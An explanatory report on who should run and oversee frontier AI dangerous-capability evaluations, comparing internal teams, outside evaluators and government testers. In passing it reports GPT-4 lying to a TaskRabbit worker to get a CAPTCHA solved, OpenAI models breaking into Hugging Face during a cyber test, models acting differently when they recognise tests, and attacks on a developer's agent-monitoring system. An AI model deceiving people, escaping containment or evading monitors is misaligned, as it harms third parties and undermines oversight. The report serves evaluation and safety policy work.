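# Who should run and oversee frontier AI model evaluations, and how the size, scope and safeguards of the testing should be disclosed

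## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and who takes part in one

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and models acting outside human control. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic put their frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) through these tests and use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

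Developers, outside evaluators and government bodies all do the testing. A developer has an internal team of its own employees. Outside evaluators belong to neither a developer nor a government. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, and METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do on their own. Some outside evaluators are embedded, meaning that their staff work inside the developer. Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers do much of the testing themselves and report it in a system card, a document they publish with the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

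### One biology evaluation, from threat to release

An evaluation starts from a description of who might try to cause harm, what they would attempt, and which missing skill a model could supply. Anthropic uses two such descriptions for biology and chemistry. Under CB-1, the model meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Under CB-2, it replaces the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

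The wording of a threshold determines which results count as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover significant help to threat actors in general. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the newer wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts, making the threshold strictly harder to reach. He also complained that the card called the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's written argument about how much risk its models pose, lists the threshold as updated.

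Next someone has to design the tasks. Testing whether a model can produce a working weapon would be too dangerous, so designers look for harmless tasks that need similar skills. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the firm Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the result. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes that description and one of an internal OpenAI test, in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet published. Using unpublished results keeps the model from recalling the answers from the literature. Success on a stand-in task, such as modifying a benign organism, is evidence but not proof that a model could do similar work with a pathogen.

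The testers then choose a snapshot, a particular version of the model and its settings. Anthropic takes snapshots at several points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows the model's underlying ability more clearly. Next, the testers try to get the model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation produces a low score, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

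The scoring method can decide the outcome of an evaluation. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, on 30 October 2026. One of its tests was a set of questions on biological risk, prepared with the firm Gryphon Scientific. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the figures. The model attempted each question 32 times and OpenAI took the most frequent answer, which was right 78.3% of the time. But the model had refused 9.4% of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score, 85.0%, by counting every refusal as correct. Only the second score exceeds the indicative threshold of 80% for what OpenAI calls High capability. Counting refusals as correct is the more cautious rule, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions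 wrong.

The same test shows why a snapshot should include the model's settings. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-Rosalind-6. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3% before any adjustment. Because the weights are the same, the 15-point gap comes from how OpenAI set up the two versions.

Interpreting an evaluation means working out what its scores show about the threat. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High threshold in three of four evaluations, so OpenAI kept the High classification, but it warned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine the model's capacity for biological harm. Anthropic had a harder case with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it gave to teams of experts. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have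 finished within 16 hours without the model. But graders had never given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because unless a developer gives that number in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether its conclusion is a measurement or a judgement call.

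A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators say they worry about this, and researchers caution that test results often fail to predict real-world behaviour.

The developer decides whether to release a model, and can release it even if it crosses a threshold. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for biology and chemistry and its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Anthropic made two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is for the public and has safeguards that block risky biology and cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

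Testing can change a model before its release. SecureBio began testing several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. In one early variant, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biology. That variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant, which refused every request. The model went public on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

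### The main kinds of test

- A question set is a fixed list of questions with a marking scheme. It is easy to repeat across models, but it measures knowledge better than the ability to carry a project through.
- An agent task gives the model a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it work through many steps.
- In expert red teaming, specialists take an attacker's point of view and probe the model for dangerous abilities or weak points, changing their approach as they learn.
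- An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only ordinary resources such as the internet.
- A test of model safeguards checks whether the measures that limit what a model does for its users, such as refusals and classifiers, stop harmful requests and let harmless ones through.

Testing a model on an agent task takes more preparation than asking it a question. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues wrote four sets of instructions for each of the 12 tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023): one telling the model what to do, one for the person preparing the computer, one for the overseer who steps in during the run, and one defining complete, partial and failed results. Their agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, managed only the easiest tasks. In the hardest kind, a phishing attack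 on a student who had agreed to take part, the agent researched a different person with the same name. Those models are long out of date, but the team's warning still applies that the scores described the particular agents they had built, and that someone with better tools or further training could get more out of the same model.

Anthropic used that method in its uplift trial on acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found such a trial only at Anthropic. Groups of that size can reveal a large effect but easily miss a moderate one. Written plans also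 don't test laboratory work. SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that models had frequently given novices incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A trial may therefore find no uplift because of errors that a later model will not make.

Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers must do both and found that most reported only one.

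Test safeguards, which are separate from model safeguards, protect the public, third parties and the testers while a test is running. In the phishing task, overseers redirected the agent's emails to their own addresses and played the student's part. Testers often remove the model safeguards to see the model's full ability, and then have to rely on the test safeguards to prevent harm.

### Four jobs that people confuse

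"Who evaluated this model?" can have four different answers.

| Job | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a test | Choosing the threat, tasks, scoring rule and threshold | Internal teams, outside evaluators, government testers, academic researchers |
| Running a test | Obtaining a snapshot, eliciting its abilities, recording and scoring the results | Internal teams, outside evaluators, government testers |
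| Reviewing a test | Checking whether someone else's methods and evidence support the conclusion | Outside evaluators and government testers that did not run it |
| Overseeing the system | Setting the rules on who must test and to what standard, and acting when they fail to | Governments and regulators, with help from standards bodies |

One evaluation may divide these jobs among several organisations. Gryphon Scientific helped design the questions for GPT-Rosalind-6, and OpenAI reported the scores. In Anthropic's uplift trial, an outside firm did the grading. Grading is part of running a test, but this did not make the whole trial an outside evaluation. Governments can also help run tests. In another system card, Anthropic lists red teaming with CAISI among its biology tests.

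One organisation may also have different roles at different times. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and in October and November it published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report. The evaluation and the reviews are different kinds of evidence. A reviewer can find a flaw in the developer's argument without running the model, but can also miss a dangerous ability that the developer's tests failed to bring out.

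The terms are also easy to confuse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in general risk management, "risk evaluation" is the stage at which someone compares a risk with set criteria and decides whether to accept it. A model evaluation only supplies evidence for that decision.

### History: outside testing from 2023 to 2024

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, and it eventually engaged more than 50. They included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, became METR in December 2023. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then tested whether it could earn money, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. In one exchange, the model told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit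 that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. But ARC had only early versions, not the one OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and fine-tuning by ARC. *ARC Evals new report* later partly supported this, reporting that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version.

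In July 2023, seven American companies promised internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, partly by independent experts (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* pointed out at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

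The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 partly divided the work of testing between developers and governments. Under the statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), developers devise and conduct safety tests, while governments set the overall framework and have a growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to build public testing capacity. In a separate paper, the UK government described the outcome as agreement to "state-led testing" before release. This is stronger than the statement, in which governments recognise a role but accept no duty to test any particular model.

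At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, as appropriate, to consider results from outside evaluators and governments. The commitments were voluntary, and the phrase "as appropriate" let the companies decide when an outside test was needed.

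The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models caused harm during a safety test by breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that fast development and sharply rising computing costs were already putting pressure on the people who test frontier models.

### Why testing before release can come too late

In January 2025 METR had already challenged the assumption, behind most of these promises, that testing should be timed to release. The assumption comes from ordinary products such as cars, which endanger people mainly once someone drives them, so a crash test before sale is early enough. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a powerful model can endanger the public in three ways while it is still inside the company.

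A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but thieves may steal the weights once they exist, even if the model is never released. Employees may misuse the model in secret. A model that pursues unintended goals may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers during internal use, or even during training. A test in the last weeks before launch does little to prevent theft, and by then the dangers from employees and from the model itself have already begun.

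METR concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities at the latest before widespread internal use. Before that, they should forecast what a planned model will be able to do and avoid building one that their precautions cannot handle. Early testing does not prevent a model from being stolen, so METR also called for stronger security, monitoring of internal use, disclosure about unreleased models and protection for whistleblowers. It still wanted developers to test before release, which it called necessary but insufficient. Customers can misuse a released model, and launch remains the right deadline for testing for that danger.

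An early form of this argument appeared in METR's own work in 2023, when Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results gave little assurance about a model trained with a hundred times the effective computation, unless someone tested it partway through training. Practice has since moved in this direction. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 included unreleased models and a review before internal deployment.

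Earlier tests have their own weakness, because the model keeps changing after them. The early GPT-4 that ARC tested was less capable than the one released to the public. Mowshowitz noted that METR, by contrast, had tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. An early result can therefore understate or overstate the danger of the final product, so testers have to repeat the tests before launch.

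A model's evaluation results can also change after launch. SecureBio regularly tests models already in use with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that experts sorted into three levels of risk. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

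## Deciding who runs which test

A developer can test its model throughout training, long before outsiders can use it, but it benefits from a reassuring result. Outside evaluators have less to gain from one, but there are few of them and they need the developer's permission to access the model. Whoever assigns the tests has to decide who has the skill and access to run each one, and who is independent enough to repeat it or judge the result.

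### Internal teams and outside evaluators compared

Internal teams know the model best. They work alongside the people who trained it, can use versions without safeguards, and can rerun a test as soon as a new snapshot exists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external connection before release.

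The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments and then compared internal and independent evaluations in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It found that internal evaluations were more mature and robust and would often be the starting point for independent ones. But it judged internal evaluations "unlikely to be sufficient", partly because people who evaluate their own company may be more forgiving than outsiders. Companies also often keep the results to themselves. A software trade group told NTIA that forcing companies to publish them would lead to less thorough examinations that find fewer problems.

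Launch dates put further pressure on an internal team. If it finds a serious problem late, it has to ask colleagues to delay a product while competitors release theirs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that races to market and has long treated safety measures as a hindrance. Outside evaluators face this pressure too, because developers often give them very little time. SecureBio started work on GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before the model's public release.

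Outside evaluators can challenge assumptions that a developer's staff share, and some have specialist knowledge that the developer lacks. Their main weakness is a shortage of people. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But one person cannot show in three weeks that no others remain. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

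Outside evaluators may also be less independent than they look. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers, and that the two groups often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, accounting and nuclear power. It describes the typical strengths and weaknesses of four kinds of auditor, which correspond closely to those who might test a frontier model.

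| Who tests | Independence | Resources | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Serves private interests | Available at once | Knows this product | Full internal access |
| Outside evaluator that the developer selects | May be lenient in order to be selected again | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Outside evaluator that a public body appoints | Has to do good work to be appointed again | Slowed by public tendering | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
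| Government tester | Answers to the public | Inflexible | Has to build it, which is easier when the public cares about the risk | Clearances and legal powers |

These are ideal types. Stein and colleagues warn that, in practice, many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work.

### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers fund, has published a report on how its members use outside assessments. It lists three purposes:

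- **Confirmation:** outsiders check the developer's own tests. They may rerun a test, review its method, or examine whether the results support the developer's conclusion.
- **Robustness:** outsiders test the model with methods of their own, or attack its safeguards as a malicious user would.
- **Supplementation:** outsiders add expertise or staff to the developer's testing.

Rerunning a test can reveal that a small change in the prompt changes the score, or that the scoring was biased. But if the test measures the wrong ability, an exact copy will too. An evaluator with a different method may find a danger that the developer never looked for, although its results will be harder to compare with the developer's.

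Outside help with a developer's own tests, such as Deloitte's grading in Anthropic's uplift trial, is useful but isn't a check on the developer. A system card can truthfully name several outside firms even if none of them was asked to challenge the developer's conclusions.

The Forum says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work. It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that few outside organisations can assess them rigorously and securely. Both points are true, but the position also benefits the Forum's funders, because it lets developers choose the evaluator, the timing and the depth of the work. Developers' own safety policies leave them similar freedom. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible".

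The Forum's advice is also partly circular. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, but the developer usually measures that distance with its own tests. If poor elicitation produced a low score, the model would receive less outside scrutiny because of a mistake that an outsider might have caught.

Critics object that self-testing is a conflict of interest, however good the work is. The engineering association IEEE raised this objection with NTIA about developers who certify their own software. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which discusses how models handle sensitive content, compares self-evaluation to companies auditing their own accounts or drug firms approving their own drugs.

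Drug firms run their own clinical trials and companies keep their own books, but they cannot give the final verdict on either. The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the critics draw from it, which is that a developer may test its own model but should not be the only judge of the results.

Stein and colleagues also divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. In the nine regimes they studied, public bodies did more of the work when the possible harm was severe or uncertain, when claims were expensive to verify, and when the evidence was sensitive. The study describes how these industries divide the work but does not measure which arrangement works best.

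Not every test needs an outside evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want more independent verification, but they accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough. They want lawmakers to decide when, using criteria such as how severe and how reversible the harm could be. A biological weapon or a large cyberattack would cause severe harm, so internal testing should rarely be enough for dangerous-capability evaluations when a model is anywhere near a threshold.

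### A scheme for assigning tests

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed way to choose. They first describe four ways to develop an evaluation. A government institute can do it alone, which gives it independence, tight security and access to classified information, but this is expensive and does little to help a profession of outside evaluators grow. The institute can also hire contractors, who bring specialist skills but require more coordination. Governments, foundations or AI companies can fund third parties to work independently, which encourages experiments and replication but makes quality harder to control. AI companies can also develop evaluations themselves, which is cheap and draws on their great expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

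To choose among these options, Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria, although they number only eight. The total reaches nine if verifiability and documentation count separately. The first four concern the risk:

1. **Knowledge of the risk.** How rare is the necessary expertise, for example in virology?
2. **Sensitive information.** Does the work need classified material? Private organisations find such material hard to use on a large scale, and some of it they cannot use at all.
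3. **Urgency.** If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the job should go to whoever can do it fastest.
4. **Incentives to prevent the harm.** The worse the harm, the more it matters that the people designing the test want to prevent it. If companies and third parties have other incentives, government should do more.

The others concern the method:

5. **Access to the model.** Some tests are suitable for any model, while others require long experimentation with a particular one. If a developer plans to publish the weights, testers need to be able to fine-tune the model, because its future users will be able to.
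6. **Cost.** Can the organisation pay for the experts, data and computation?
7. **Knowledge of the method.** Does it know how to prompt models or study their inner workings?
8. **Verifiability and documentation.** Could a public body tell whether the finished test works? If it could, leaving the job to an organisation with a conflict of interest is less risky.

The decision then has two steps. The first is to rule out anyone without the necessary expertise, clearance, access or money. The second is to choose the most suitable of those who remain, considering who would produce a working test fastest and who is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the person deciding should also ask whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take.

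Thurnherr and colleagues don't weight the criteria, and they acknowledge that the scheme is too coarse to settle every case. The scheme is useful because it makes people state their reasons. For example, a government that gives a test to the developer because time is short can revisit the decision when it has more time.

### From developing a test to running it

The scheme is about who should develop tests, which is a different job from running them. Expertise, secrecy and incentives matter in much the same way for both, but access and cost can be very different.

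Uplift trials take much more to run than to develop. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that developing a trial using public biological information would be fairly cheap and would not require extensive access to the model. To run its trial, Anthropic needed participants, graders and a version of Claude without safeguards, which only Anthropic could supply. Someone also has to pay again whenever an important new model needs the same trial.

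Timing also affects who can run a test. People can design one long before a model exists, but to influence the release they have to run it after a suitable snapshot is available and before the launch. This favours internal teams and outsiders who already have access and a secure place to work.

Designing a test and running it sometimes overlap. Testers who elicit a model's abilities by hand learn what works by trying things on that model, so developing the test can require as much access to the model as running it. Interpreting the score may also require detailed knowledge of how the test was made. Separating the designer from the tester is therefore easiest for a question set with fixed answers and hardest for open-ended red teaming.

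### Three tests and who should run them

Thurnherr and colleagues apply their criteria to tests of biological weapons and cyberattacks. They don't cover automated AI research, in which a model does the work of an AI company's researchers, but their criteria can be applied to it too. The criteria lead to the following division of responsibility for running the tests.

| What the test measures | Who should lead | Who should repeat it | Where the criteria conflict |
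|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can guide someone through making an advanced biological weapon | Government tester | Internal team and an outside biology evaluator, using unclassified tasks | Secrecy against verifiability |
| Whether a model can break into a computer network | Outside evaluator | Internal team during training, and a government tester with stronger tools | Independence against access and secure facilities |
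| Whether a model can automate AI research | Internal team | Embedded evaluator, and an outside evaluator with its own tasks | Access against independence |

**Biological weapons.** Thurnherr and colleagues would leave a test of detailed weapon instructions to government, because such a test may need classified information and deep access to the model, and the possible harm is very large. They warn against exaggerating the need for clearances, because much biological testing measures harmless skills, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure failed. They propose funding third parties to develop tests that use only unclassified information, and perhaps requiring companies to develop some too.

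The government tester should therefore lead on the classified part, while a specialist such as SecureBio and the internal team repeat what they can with unclassified tasks. But a classified test is hard for anyone else to check. The developer cannot rerun it on the next snapshot, and the public has to trust a result without seeing the questions. If the unclassified results were more reassuring, readers would see only those. The government tester should at least publish whether it reached the same conclusion as the specialist and the internal team.

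Urgency may also justify departing from the rest of the scheme. If no adequate test exists and a more capable model is a few weeks from release, the developer may be the only one who can build a test in time. The developer's result can serve as a stopgap until a government tester has a better one.

**Network attacks.** For black-box tests, which use only what goes into the model and what comes out, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend much the same mixture of publicly funded third parties and company tests. Expertise exists inside and outside government, and much of the necessary information is unclassified. Stein and colleagues instead group tests that give the model extensive tools with tests that examine its inner workings, and want public bodies directly involved in both when the risk is critical. Real attackers would use good tools, so on this view government should take part in any realistic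 test of a network attack.

The two recommendations are compatible if an outside evaluator leads and a government tester repeats the test with better tools. If both get a low score, poor elicitation is less likely to be the cause. The internal team should also run the test, since it can test during training.

Neither scheme has a criterion for whether the tester can contain the model. Even OpenAI, which has far more money and staff than any non-profit evaluator, failed to contain its models during a cyber evaluation, and they broke into Hugging Face. An outside organisation without a secure test environment isn't capable of running such a test, however independent it is. If it uses the developer's environment instead, it depends on the company it is supposed to check.

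**Automated AI research.** The company's internal team has to lead this testing. A realistic test uses the company's code, computers and unpublished methods, and its researchers know which tasks would matter most if a model could do them. The test also has to come early, because the danger can begin when employees first use the model.

But the developer has a severe conflict of interest. It wants the model to be good at research because that would speed up its own work, and reporting that the model had passed a threshold could bring restrictions on that work. An internal result therefore needs an independent check, and most outside evaluators do not have enough access to provide one.

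Charnock and colleagues propose embedded evaluators for risks of this kind. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, stay at the company continuously, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The proposal focuses on how a developer monitors and restricts its internal AI agents and on whether its models pursue unintended goals, but an evaluator with that access could also watch or rerun a test of automated research.

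An outside evaluator should add its own tests. METR already has tasks for measuring how well models do AI research, and the Frontier Model Forum cites them as an example of methods that differ from those developers typically use. The Forum also recommends rerunning a developer's tests when a model falls just below a threshold for autonomous AI research. An honest mistake or a convenient choice of scoring rule could most easily change the conclusion when the result is that close.

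### Which organisations and countries have the means

Whoever is assigned a test must be able to run the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. An organisation that controls only the design may write good tasks but still depend on someone else to run them.

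Ten government institutes had roles across three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In each exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the last one, on AI agents, in which France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three.

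Kenya's researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but according to the published reports the lead ran those tasks and set the scoring. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice the errors in Kiswahili had little control over it. Canada's similar position suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain who runs models. Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative. The documents may also omit some runs that took place.

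Of the twelve African evaluation projects in the same study, only the two that gave African teams full authority over both design and infrastructure reached what Adan and colleagues rate as high independence. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. One of the two, a South African project on sentiment in local languages, used university hardware and some rented computing, without outside funding. Independent testing of released models can therefore be cheap. The project does not show the same for testing frontier models before release, and none of the five benchmarking projects documented access to an unreleased version or to the internals of a proprietary model.

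Government testing on the scale that Stein and colleagues recommend would be far more expensive. They roughly estimate that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. Private capacity may grow faster, but developers themselves are initiating some of that growth. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice.

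Countries could respond to the shortage by specialising. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could run the most critical tests on behalf of the others. This would avoid duplicating expensive work and limit the number of people who handle dangerous material. Adan and colleagues worry that such sharing leaves the other countries dependent, since they could take part without being able to choose the tests or repeat them. They propose that each participant in a joint test lead at least one part, with its own access to the model and written terms on how long that access lasts. A developer or host government may not grant that much access for a classified weapons test. The other countries could still rerun the unclassified tasks if they had access to the model and enough computing power.

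## What government testers can and cannot do

A government can build a test around classified information about who might attack and how. It has no model to sell, and it can warn the agencies that would respond to an attack. In the EU it can legally demand access to a model, but elsewhere it depends on developers to cooperate. In 2026, the US government stopped its own testers from publishing their findings.

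### What a government adds

Testers most need classified information when they describe the threat a model poses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers its first year of work, says that tracing how a model's abilities could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Without it, a tester may check whether the model has a skill that attackers already have, and overlook the skill they need.

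A government tester can also choose which risks to examine without the commercial pressures that developers and outside evaluators face, and it is closer to the people who would have to respond to an attack. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In the US, CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who give feedback on evaluations. If a test showed that a new model could break into hospital networks, these agencies could start strengthening the defences before the model was released.

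### How the UK AI Security Institute works

The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it can test a model only if the developer agrees. It asks developers for the version of the model they plan to release and for a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It also wants to fine-tune the model and switch its other safeguards on and off. It wants to talk regularly with the developer's own evaluators before and during the test, including about their results and the best ways to elicit the model's abilities.

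Seeing the developer's results first could influence the institute's judgement. As one protection, the institute designs and approves its experiments before it receives the model. It writes down the tasks, the scoring rules, the elicitation plan and the kind of claims it expects to make. Only the final prompts and settings have to wait until the testers can try them on the model.

The institute concentrates on models likely to match or exceed the best existing ones. In its first year it tested what they could do in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, whether they could act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well their safeguards worked. It also studied effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs.

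Time before a release is short, so the institute planned three tiers of testing.

| Tier | What the testers do | When they do it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | At the start, to find possible concerns | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies and some expert red teaming | When light tests suggest a relevant increase in ability | 1–2 weeks |
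| Elevated | Full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift trial | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard test | Several weeks |

A model that needed all three tiers could take more than a month to test. The institute has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but it doesn't yet know how similar the two would have to be.

Testing in tiers also has a weakness, because if a light test misses a dangerous ability, nobody starts the deeper tests that might find it. The institute says it doesn't know how reliably light tests predict the results of deeper ones. It tries to give partial credit for unfinished tasks, which shows whether a model is close to succeeding. It also avoids generalising from one kind of cyber task to another, because it found that a model's performance can differ greatly between them.

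The institute reports its findings to the developer before release, which gives the developer a chance to improve its safeguards. But a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass, so the institute wants developers to promise not to log its queries. Within the institute, staff use code names for developers and for each pre-release test, and only people on a named list can see the sensitive material.

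The public sees much less. The institute has published its methods, test results for four large language models, and Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Other findings appear in developers' system cards. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found. This shows that the institute finds real problems, but developers write the cards and decide how to describe what it found.

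The institute did not claim that its tests could certify a model as safe. In its early paper, it called the science "too nascent" for that and admitted that its elicitation was far from showing everything a determined attacker could get out of a model.

That paper predates the institute's name change in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) does not revisit certification. It still describes open questions about how to test AI agents, and the international guidance it presents does not cover how to interpret results. The institute's earlier view therefore probably still holds. Its tests can show that a model is dangerous or that a safeguard fails, but a reassuring result is much weaker evidence of safety.

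### The US centre and its agreements

The US government set up its testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in 2025. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the events below happened while it was called CAISI.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match the priorities of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

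The agreements are voluntary and let the centre test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, staff from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified facilities. CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That number alone is a poor measure of the depth of the work, because a quick set of questions and a month of red teaming would each count as one evaluation.

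The centre used to publish some of its assessments. In June 2026, officials told it to stop publishing them while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also told it to remove the May announcement from its website. The centre kept testing, but in November it was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

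Executive Order 14409 gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security computer systems. The order's text in the Federal Register requires the government to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the government asks participating developers to share such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", companies that get it earlier than the public.

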